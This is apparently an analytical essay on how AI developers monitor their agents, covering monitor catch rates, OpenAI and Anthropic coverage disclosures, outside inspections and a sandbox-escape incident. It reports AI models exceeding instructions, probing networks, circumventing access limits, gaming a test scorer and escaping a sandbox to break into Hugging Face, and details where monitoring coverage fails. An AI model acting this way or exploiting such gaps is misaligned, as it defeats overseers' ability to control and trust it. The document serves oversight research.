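> In October the monitor flagged 160 of 200 staged harmful runs (80%) and 1% of harmless runs. The harmful runs covered file deletion and data leaks. Transcripts were up to 40,000 tokens long, and the monitor read the agent's actions and full reasoning. The result applies to version 3 of the agent at its normal reasoning setting and version 2 of the monitor.

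A reviewer can compare each part of this entry with the deployment. If the agent's real transcripts often exceed 200,000 tokens, the test provides little evidence about them. Teams that run the agent with a monitor that can't see its reasoning need a separate figure. In Assurance 2.0 terms, each mismatch is an undercutting doubt.

The number of test runs also affects how precisely the catch rate can be estimated. If a monitor catches 160 of 200 independent runs, its true catch rate on runs of that kind is probably between 74% and 85%. The range is wider if many of the runs repeat the same scenario.

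### Staged tests and real misconduct

All of these experiments use staged misconduct, and real misconduct may look different. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test transcripts. A company could honestly report a miss rate of 0.2% when a different test would have shown 23%. AISI calls it "a difficult, unsolved problem" to show that staged transcripts represent the harm that would occur in deployment.

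Staged tests can also be unfairly hard. OpenAI notes that its worrying findings about Astra come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and a model without that instruction may never try. Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. According to Ifeng, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

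Better-behaved models make the problem harder because they provide fewer real examples of misconduct. Guan and colleagues partly get around this by including tests that involve no misconduct, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem a model used to solve a problem. They found some evidence that monitors' results on these neutral tests correlate with their results on misbehavior, at least for current models.

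A staged test can reveal a fault even if it isn't realistic. A monitor that refuses to judge a whole class of transcripts has a problem the company should fix, even if no real agent ever launders money. A monitor that detects a security scan but treats it as acceptable could do the same in a real case. Successes in staged tests are weaker evidence, because the tests might have been easy.

The company should therefore test its monitor on several sets of transcripts made in different ways and base its claim on the lowest catch rate. For AISI's monitor, that would be 77% instead of 99.8%. The 77% is only the worst result anyone has found so far, and a new test set could produce a lower one.

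## What AI developers disclose about their own coverage

Only people with access to a company's systems can count how much of its agents' activity a monitor read. Most public figures come from blog posts and risk reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe their internal monitoring. The two companies measure different sets of activity in different units, so readers have to work out what each figure is a share of before comparing them.

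### OpenAI's 0.1%

In March 2026 OpenAI explained how it monitors the coding agents its staff use, and *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitoring in detail. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, and reads the whole conversation, including the agent's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, it assigns a category and a severity and alerts staff to suspicious cases. People see only the interactions it flags, which OpenAI presents as a way to limit how much of its employees' work other people read.

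By then the system had operated for five months and read tens of millions of agent runs. No real conversation received the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for misconduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 received a moderate rating, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. Through the monitoring, OpenAI also found that its own instructions had encouraged an agent to keep trying to get around an access restriction. It rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

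OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring, mostly from bespoke or local setups. Because the figure covers only coding traffic, an agent that answers email could go entirely unmonitored without changing it. Coverage estimates depend on which traffic is counted. According to Constantin, METR later estimated that the share of traffic eligible for monitoring was lower for all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models than for Codex alone.

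"Traffic" is also ambiguous, since it could mean sessions, actions or words. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, and ten of them use an unmonitored local setup. Those ten are only 0.1% of sessions, but if they include 2,000 actions each while ordinary sessions average 20, they contain about 9% of all actions.

Even if the 0.1% figure is accurate, it can be a lot of activity, since it would mean 10,000 of every ten million runs. These runs are also unlikely to be typical, because engineers usually build a custom setup to do something the standard tool can't.

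OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor misses in real traffic, which limits what the clean record can show. Suppose the monitor read 20 million runs and found no scheming. By the rule of three, the rate of scheming that it would flag is probably below 1 in 6.7 million. If it catches half of all scheming, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3.3 million. If it catches only one case in 1,000, because a scheming model would be careful, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,700. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real use in several ways.

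### From one reviewer to several layers

By July OpenAI had found that a model able to work alone for very long periods did things during limited internal use that the company's tests before deployment had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, and it also posted them to a public GitHub project. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A safeguard that judges single actions could read all of them and still miss this, so a high coverage figure would not reveal the problem.

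OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it. To test the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct than the old system, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed run, the model explored other machines on the network without a good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI cautioned that the model does not always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is useful evidence that the new system is better, but nobody could calculate a catch rate from it.

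In October OpenAI published a fuller account of its monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers, followed by a human response:

| Layer | What does the checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal calculations instead of its text |
| 1 | A reviewer built on a language model |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
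| 3 | An automated investigation |

A single coverage figure is ambiguous when a monitoring system has several layers. If a probe that uses little compute checks all activity and sends 2% of it to a model-based reviewer, the company could accurately report either 100% or 2% coverage, depending on which layer it meant. A safety case should therefore give a figure for each layer and explain what determines whether activity reaches the next one.

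OpenAI checks its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming (in which people play the attacker) and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could help with the problem it admitted in March, because they can find misconduct that the monitor judged harmless. They are much better at finding common misconduct than rare misconduct. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that the monitor had passed and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that at most one in 1,000 such runs is harmful. That rate would still allow up to 10,000 harmful runs in ten million.

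OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, prioritizes sandboxes during research and close monitoring during internal deployment. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. If the sandbox works, a coverage gap during research matters less, so a safety case that leaves research runs unmonitored needs evidence that it works. In the July incident, the model got around its sandbox to reach GitHub, which is a reason to ask for that evidence.

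OpenAI has also begun to describe the documents where such evidence would belong. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

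Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Incident reports are valuable, but they don't replace coverage figures, because six incidents could come from well-behaved models that the company monitored closely or from badly behaved models that it hardly monitored.

### Anthropic's pilot report

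Anthropic's (2025) *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* includes monitoring as part of a larger argument about one model, Claude Opus 4. The report defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic's automated monitoring was still a pilot. It covered a large majority of internal use of Claude Code, the tool through which the model could most often take consequential actions, and people audited a small part of the same use. Anthropic discloses more about the first week of internal deployment, when staff generated about 15,000 runs. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reviewed more than 95% of them, and a researcher read the 50 or so that it picked out as most suspicious, or about one in 300 of all runs.

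Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some of the other checks. Claude Code showed users rare commands for approval before running them, but the company considered this review weak, and most users approved code changes automatically.

The report's list of possible improvements contains its clearest account of what went unmonitored. Anthropic proposed to extend automatic monitoring to most of the places where its staff used agents. It also wanted a monitoring tool that teams could easily add to experimental agents. It thought these agents were likely to have "greater affordances and less monitoring, in many cases" than Claude Code. An affordance is something the agent can do, such as changing a live system. If the same is true at OpenAI, the custom setups in its 0.1% could account for far more than 0.1% of the risk.

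Anthropic also estimated how much these improvements would help, which developers rarely do for a monitoring gap. It thought monitoring tools for experimental agents could cut the risk by as much as half, and that monitoring most internal use, with the power to stop an agent, could cut it by more than a factor of ten. On the higher estimates, at least half of the remaining risk came through experimental agents, and more than nine tenths came through activity that better monitoring could have stopped.

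These estimates are compatible with a rating of "very low". If the risk were one in 100,000, for example, a tenfold cut would bring it to one in a million, and a reader might call both very low. Anthropic gave no such number and reported that its staff could not agree on a precise probability. It based the rating on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring that it called "incomplete but nontrivial". It warned that a serious weakening of any of these could raise the risk substantially.

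One of its tests showed that Opus 4 was very bad at choosing when to misbehave under intermittent monitoring, but somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored situations differed obviously. This supports treating a structural gap as more serious than a sampling gap of the same size.

Anthropic recorded the unmonitored agents as something close to what Assurance 2.0 calls a residual doubt. It described the gap, roughly estimated the gap's share of the risk and gave reasons for accepting the total risk. The main omission was an upper limit for that total.

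### A tenth of the prompts

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, the next in the series, makes much the same argument about a more capable model. Published in February 2026, it again rates the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.5, covered at least 10% of most users' Claude Code prompts.

If "most users" meant 60% of them, all equally active, a 10% minimum for those users would guarantee coverage of 6% of all prompts. The guaranteed share would be lower if the heaviest users were among the other 40%. Actual coverage could also have been much higher, so readers can't tell whether it had fallen since the pilot, when the monitor covered "a large majority" of use.

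| Account | What the monitor covered | What the developer placed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Standard internal coding deployments | Under 0.1% of traffic, mostly bespoke or local setups |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 pilot | A large majority of internal Claude Code use | Many other internal uses, including many experimental agents |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | At least 10% of the Claude Code prompts of most users | Some internal uses and all use by customers |

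Anthropic lists several weaknesses of its safeguards. Its automatic monitors missed some internal uses and all external uses. Anthropic had tested some of the monitors but never the whole process. It had made only a modest effort to find out how reliably employees report bad behavior, and was not confident that it would hear about every important kind.

Anthropic considers how a misaligned model might spread a plan to other copies of itself, and replies that the model would have to use channels that are monitored "by automatic monitoring or informally by employees". An employee who happens to read an internal message may well notice something strange. But a safety case should count this separately from automatic monitoring that reads a known share of activity, because employees read messages only by chance.

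The argument reaches its rating by way of eight routes to catastrophe. For each one, Anthropic judges how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of bad intentions and how much from monitoring and related safeguards. It never rates monitoring as a strong factor. It rates it moderate for five routes and weak for three. Four of the eight show the pattern:

| Route | How often the model would have to misbehave | Reassurance from monitoring |
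|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Often | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important experiments | Rarely | Moderate |
| Hiding security flaws in code | Rarely | Moderate |
| Keeping an unauthorized deployment running inside Anthropic | Sometimes | Weak |

These ratings can be explained by how easy each kind of misconduct is to recognize. Deliberately poor research is hard to recognize even when a monitor reads it, because it resembles ordinary mistakes, whereas sabotage of an important experiment would be obvious to anyone who saw it. Sampling alone would suggest the opposite ratings, because a random sample is better at finding frequent misconduct than a single act.

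Besides the sample, Anthropic relies on researchers, who usually watch the model do its most important work, and on a person reviewing code before it enters the shared codebases. It says that catching even a small percentage of attempts would probably prevent catastrophe, because staff would then look for the others and could undo most of the harm. This argument is good if the model makes many attempts, but if it makes only two or three, the moderate rating has to rest mainly on the people watching and reviewing. Anthropic had not measured how reliably they would notice an attempt.

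The unauthorized deployment route has the least support. Anthropic rates monitoring as weak for this route and the model's lack of bad intentions as moderate, and lists no other moderate or strong factor. It explains that limits on the model's abilities, though not listed, indirectly support many of its conclusions. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 would probably make mistakes or reveal its plans in writing, so even "relatively modest" safeguards should be enough.

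The rating therefore depends on both the model's capabilities and the monitoring's coverage. Anthropic can accept a gap because this model would have difficulty exploiting it. The same gap could be unacceptable with a more capable model.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also publishes a broader Risk Report on its models. In the August 2026 edition, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

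The same report disclosed a large gap in a different safeguard. Since May 2025, Anthropic has released some models with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models. The gap lasted eleven months and included 133 million chats, or about 400,000 a day. The classifiers are meant to detect misuse by people rather than misconduct by models, but the gap is structural, like an unmonitored agent channel.

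Anthropic's disclosure is informative partly because it includes a count. If the company's models had handled 100 billion chats over the same period, it could have described the gap as 0.13% of traffic. That would have sounded much like OpenAI's figure, and few readers would have guessed that it meant 133 million conversations. A gap record should give both the count and the percentage of traffic.

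Risk reports also go out of date. The pilot used evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalized it on 26 October, more than two months later. The August 2026 report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. thezvi (2026) comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. A company can put a new model into internal use within that time, so a safety case that cites a coverage figure should include the dates the figure applies to.

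### What GovAI asked for

GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic's figures leave out the filters that come after the monitor.

OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently. GovAI objects that this gives outsiders little information if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. For example, if employees reported 30 cases and the monitor flagged them all, then by the rule of three it probably misses no more than 10% of similar cases. But the result provides no evidence about how well the monitor catches misconduct too subtle for employees to notice, which is the main reason to have one.

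GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of staged attack transcripts that the whole monitoring process sends to human reviewers.
3. Report the share of those transcripts that reviewers then escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the staged attacks similar to the attacks a real misaligned model might attempt.

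Multiplying the first three figures gives an estimate of the share of attacks that staff would escalate. Suppose the company with the coding agent monitors 90% of outputs, its process sends 60% of staged attacks to people, and reviewers escalate 75% of the attacks they receive. Staff would then escalate about 40% of real attacks, if those resemble the staged ones and are no more common in unmonitored outputs than in monitored ones. If the company also had a monitor that flags 95% of staged attacks and published only that figure, readers would probably think its monitoring was more than twice as good as it is.

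The fourth recommendation matters because OpenAI's 30 minutes start only when an interaction ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour task, the review could come about eight and a half hours later.

GovAI explains that the figures on staged attacks are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones, so the second and third recommendations depend on the fifth. The fifth is also the hardest to carry out, as AISI's tests of one monitor against different sets of staged attacks showed. Companies could still publish how they made their staged attacks and report results from more than one set.

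GovAI's recommendations leave out some information that a safety case needs. The share monitored in each type of deployment does not show what the unmonitored agents can do. GovAI also doesn't ask for false-alarm rates. Without them, readers can't tell whether reviewers have time to examine flags properly. The company also decides how to divide its deployments into types, so it could group a small number of unmonitored, powerful agents with a large number of monitored, ordinary ones and still report high coverage for that type.

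GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about their offline monitoring. It knew of no such publication from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Companies that publish nothing may still monitor, but outsiders have no coverage figure to examine. The two companies that publish figures also receive most of the criticism for their gaps, which gives the others a reason not to publish. Readers comparing developers should give more credit to a company that admits a gap than to one that discloses nothing.

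### How far to trust a developer's own figures

Developers have information that nobody else has. An outside evaluator could not easily have reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months, or known that experimental agents tend to have more power and less monitoring than the standard tool. Rejecting self-reported figures would leave most safety cases with very little evidence about coverage.

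A developer's disclosure of a monitoring gap is stronger evidence than a report that mentions no gaps. A company has little reason to invent an unmonitored channel, so a channel it discloses almost certainly exists. But suppose a company with a serious unmonitored channel would find and disclose it only half the time. A report that mentions no such channel is then twice as likely if the company has none. A reader who started at even odds should become 67% confident that there is no such channel, which isn't nearly enough for a safety case.

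Outside review helps, but it often starts from the developer's own documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with a description of the differences, which lets readers see what changed after outside review. METR recommended the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally sent it.

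A review of documents is less likely to find activity that the developer has overlooked. Suppose a company's records list a million calls to its model in a month, and the monitor read 999,000 of them. The company reports 99.9% coverage. But one team built its own agent and never registered it, and that agent made another 200,000 calls, none of which the monitor read. Real coverage was about 83%. The company calculated its figure honestly, and a reviewer who checked the calculation would find no mistake, because the records it was based on left out the agent's calls.

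To find the missing calls, the company needs a count that doesn't come from the monitoring system. Anthropic's pilot report suggested regular audits of internal computing use, including how much traffic each employee's account sends to each model. The audits were meant to detect unauthorized deployments, but they could also check a coverage figure. The unregistered agent still has to run on the company's servers, and the server records would show 1.2 million calls. The company would then know it had 201,000 unread calls to explain instead of 1,000.

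## What outside inspectors found when they measured coverage

Evaluators who work inside a developer can compare its coverage figures with the systems that produced them. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and then, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August.

### Three weeks at OpenAI

The two evaluators at OpenAI read the monitor's code, prompts and settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers who worked on monitoring, safety systems and security. Constantin reports that the evaluators used company devices that never left the building and had an escort on site.

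They wrote a 61-page internal report, and Rein and Kaufman published a short account of the exercise on 22 October. It covers the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system by then, and the evaluators did not measure coverage after the changes.

METR also found flaws that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR has not checked this.

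### What each percentage is a share of

Apart from METR's own account, the fullest account of the coverage estimates is Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Each estimate has a different denominator. The Responses API in the table is an interface that software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models.

| METR's estimate | What it is a share of | Main weakness |
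|---|---|---|
| 75% to 94% eligible | Internal agent traffic on the Responses API from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Leaves out a research service of unknown size |
| 99.2% eligible | The part of that traffic that came from Codex agents | Counts what should reach the monitor, not what did |
| About 10% unread | Eligible Codex traffic from May to July | OpenAI had not logged the data needed for a firm estimate |
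| Under 0.2% errors | Requests to the monitor | Rests on information that OpenAI showed the evaluators |

Because Codex traffic is part of the wider body, the top two estimates allow a rough calculation for all the other agents. If Codex produced a share $x$ of the traffic and a share $r$ of the rest was eligible, the overall eligible share is

$$0.992x + r(1-x)$$

If Codex produced half the traffic, $r$ must be between about 51% and 89% for the total to fall between 75% and 94%. The monitoring system would then not have covered between about 11% and 49% of the other agents' activity. A safety case that quoted only the Codex figure would be accurate, but its readers would not know about this gap.

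The wider estimate is also less certain than its range suggests. METR attached "substantial uncertainty in both directions" to it, so the true share could lie outside the range. It also excludes agents that ran on OpenAI's internal research inference service, a separate system for running models, because METR could not work out how much traffic that service carried. If the service carried a fifth of all agent activity, the eligible share of all activity could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, depending on how much of that fifth was eligible. Since the service's share of activity is unknown, nobody can calculate the actual range.

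When the exercise began, the monitor also did not cover training runs that used reinforcement learning, although OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of them between March and June. Missing harmful behavior during training can be worse than missing it later, because training may build the behavior into the model. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

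### Eligible traffic that the monitor skipped

Eligible traffic can still go unread because of an error, a bug or load shedding, in which an overloaded system drops some of its work. Errors seem to have been a minor problem at OpenAI. The skipped memory events were a much bigger one. Combining METR's 10% estimate for them with the eligible share gives

$$0.992 \times 0.90 \approx 0.89$$

Together, the two estimates imply that the monitor read about 89% of Codex traffic. Multiplying them is valid only if both count the same units, such as requests or words. The estimate that the monitor skipped 10% is rough because OpenAI had not recorded the data METR needed to measure it. Coverage would be about 94% if the monitor skipped 5%, and about 79% if it skipped 20%.

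The average also does not show that the gap would have been confined to long runs. An agent condenses its memory only after it has done enough work to fill it, so short runs would have lost nothing. If long runs produced 40% of the eligible traffic, the monitor missed a quarter of what happened in them. Agents work alone for longest in these runs, and OpenAI had reported in July that such work produced misconduct its earlier tests had not caught. A company that finds this kind of gap in its own monitoring should therefore calculate coverage separately for long runs.

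OpenAI's staff already knew about the skipped events, but the evaluators estimated the size of the gap, which a safety case needs more than the fact that a gap existed. In OpenAI's favor, they also confirmed that the monitor received everything an agent had seen, with a few minor exceptions.

### Why OpenAI's March figure can also be true

In March, OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring. METR's estimates imply that about 11% of Codex traffic went unread between May and July, more than 100 times that share. The two figures measure different things, so both could be correct.

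OpenAI seems to have counted traffic that was never monitored at all, mostly from custom setups. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and sends all but eight to its monitor, which skips a tenth of the activity in the sessions it receives. The company could correctly report that 0.08% of its sessions never reached the monitor, even though the monitor read only about 90% of the activity.

That doesn't explain everything, because METR also found that 0.8% of Codex traffic was ineligible, at least eight times OpenAI's figure. But OpenAI's March figure is for an earlier version of the system, and "coding traffic" may not mean the same thing as Codex traffic. A gap of that size could open within months if one busy team adopted a setup that nobody had connected to the monitor. OpenAI's figure may also have been too low in March. To find out, readers would need both figures for the same traffic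 in the same weeks.

The 75% to 94% range is even harder to compare with OpenAI's March figure, which covered only coding, because the range includes every kind of internal agent on that interface.

Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports that METR advises developers to avoid such confusion by keeping a careful record of every time they run a model and comparing it with the monitor's logs. Like a comparison with server records, this would reveal an unregistered agent. It should also reveal skipped events, which would appear in the developer's record but not in the monitor's logs. METR also wants developers to require explicit approval for unmonitored requests, which would produce a list of known gaps and who approved each one.

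### The earlier pilot at Anthropic

In a smaller evaluation at Anthropic, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's internal agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues use the exercise to argue that outsiders can learn things on site that they could not learn from documents.

The two coverage gaps, in traffic outside Claude Code and in calls to subagents, support this argument to different degrees. Anthropic had already disclosed that its automatic monitoring missed some internal uses, so a careful reader of its risk reports would have expected unmonitored traffic outside Claude Code. The missing subagent calls resulted from a bug. Engineers can't document a bug they don't know about, so a reviewer who had only their description of how the system was meant to work would have no reason to suspect one.

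The bug could also have greatly reduced coverage. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions itself and starts five subagents, which take 40 actions each. A monitor that reads only the main agent's actions covers 20 of 220, or about 9%. A company that measures coverage by session would still count this session as covered.

METR found another flaw in how Anthropic's software selected traffic for monitoring, and described it as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. This is probably the best evidence that inspectors' access matters.

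The pilot covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring, and according to Charnock and colleagues, METR's account does not mention any test of whether flagged cases reached a reviewer. The pilot's results are therefore evidence about coverage and catch rate, but not about the later steps needed for someone to act on a flag.

### The case for inspectors who stay

Charnock and colleagues want developers to host continuous embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access. Their main reason for making them continuous is that developers keep changing their monitoring as they deploy new agents, so findings go out of date.

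When METR published its estimates from the OpenAI exercise, they described the monitoring system as it had been three months earlier. Since then, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor than the model before it. A safety case written in November could cite the estimates as a record of past coverage, but not as evidence of current coverage.

Occasional visits can also miss a gap completely. The skipped memory events went unread for about three months. If inspectors had come for one day every six months, on dates unrelated to the gap, they would have had roughly an even chance of missing it. They might have found traces afterwards, but OpenAI had not logged the data that would have made this easy. A gap that only an inspection can find lasts on average for half the interval between inspections, as with faults in shutdown valves. That average is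 three months for visits every six months, and three or four days for weekly checks by resident evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar work, and that developers give reasons when they refuse a request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and investigate after serious incidents or major changes. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews as an interim arrangement, but not as an equivalent.

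Resident evaluators could run agent activity through the live system to see whether the monitor reads it, and compare what staff tell them with what they observe. But they may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they inspect. METR's policy of not taking payment for such assessments reduces this risk, although a developer can still decide whether to invite the evaluators back.

### Cost, secrecy and legal exposure

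Developers have reasons to hesitate over outside assessments. Engineers, lawyers and security staff have to spend time vetting the evaluators, setting up their devices and escorting them. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident alone used about $400,000 in API credits. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of the staff work resembles what a company does for any new employee, and that standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce it. They expect the benefits to far outweigh the time and money spent. That seems likely if an assessment prevents even one serious incident, but nobody has measured it.

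The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to deal with. Keeping evaluators at several developers continuously would take many more people than the one or two who carried out the first exercises, and organizations might have to move staff off pre-release testing. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will produce more qualified evaluators over time. Until it does, evaluators have to choose what to cover, and agents with access to live systems are a sensible place to start.

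Secrecy is a more delicate problem because evaluators on site may accidentally overhear a conversation about a training method or learn how engineers approach a problem. Proposed remedies include limited permissions, supervised work and company-owned devices, similar to what OpenAI arranged. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

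An evaluator may also discover a failure in monitoring that the developer has publicly praised. The evaluator's records could then end up in court. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing one.

Charnock and colleagues largely concede the point. Assessments are meant to find such problems, so developers will have to accept some exposure. Confidentiality agreements, a chance to correct factual errors and agreed rules for handling court orders could limit that exposure.

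They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This would protect developers, but it would distort the public record too much to be worth it. Suppose ten developers host assessments, four of them have a serious coverage gap, and three of those four withdraw. The public would see seven reports, only one of which describes a serious gap, and might conclude that the problem affects one developer in seven when it affects four in ten. If developers insist on exit clauses, evaluators should at least be free to announce that an assessment began and that the developer ended it.

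### How much an inspection can establish

An inspector who finds an unmonitored channel has shown that it existed on the day of the inspection. It is much harder to determine how many other gaps remain.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a second catch already have marks. The same method can estimate how many coverage gaps exist. Suppose a company's staff list eight gaps and outside evaluators, searching separately, find six, three of which are on the staff's list. The evaluators found three of the eight gaps the staff knew about, so they probably found about three in eight of all gaps. Their six gaps would then suggest a total of 16. The two groups have found 11 between them, which leaves about five that nobody has found.

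The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it is probably too low because a gap that is hard for staff to notice is likely to be hard for outsiders too. The method also works only if the evaluators search before they see the staff's list. Even so, a developer and its evaluators could make this comparison with little effort, and a small overlap between their lists would suggest that both had missed many gaps.

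Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* applies this approach to monitoring, and the first of its six claims concerns coverage. The approach suits safety cases well because evaluators can test a claim such as "the monitor read at least 95% of agent actions in October." But evaluators who test only a developer's claims could miss a channel that no claim mentions, so they also need time to investigate beyond those claims.

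How much of this readers see depends on the terms of publication. For the OpenAI exercise, METR and Redwood agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, and OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". Bot Mutiny reports that even the leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version of the internal report that OpenAI had redacted. METR stands by every finding it published, but it had no right of its own to describe what OpenAI removed.

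METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from two months earlier, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigation's conclusions except where noted. The coverage estimates come without such a statement. A safety case can still use them, but it shouldn't treat the absence of other published gaps as evidence that the evaluators found no others.

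Newer arrangements improve on some of this. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes plans for outside evaluators to monitor measures such as how well the company oversees its agents. If the evaluators calculate such a measure the same way every quarter, readers can see whether it is rising or falling, which they can't do with the March and July figures for OpenAI.

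OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped", meaning limited by agreed rules, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If this right works as described, Apollo's evaluators can tell the public which parts of OpenAI they could not examine, much as nuclear inspectors can report a refusal.

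## What incident investigations showed about unmonitored activity

An inspector can measure a coverage gap without finding out whether anything harmful happened in it. Incident investigators start from the harm and look for why nobody stopped it. The most useful case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has published an account, and staff from METR and Redwood Research have published another.

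### The Hugging Face incident

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in a sandbox and, to measure the models' full abilities, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the sandbox and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. METR counted roughly 700 participating agents and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

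OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on these tests because the company had concentrated them on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work such as training and testing. OpenAI separately decided to switch off the classifiers, which was defensible because a test with them on would have measured the classifiers as well as the model. With neither running, OpenAI depended on the sandbox and ordinary network security tools.

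Those tools did raise alerts, and staff had noticed something odd even earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and exploring the internal network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
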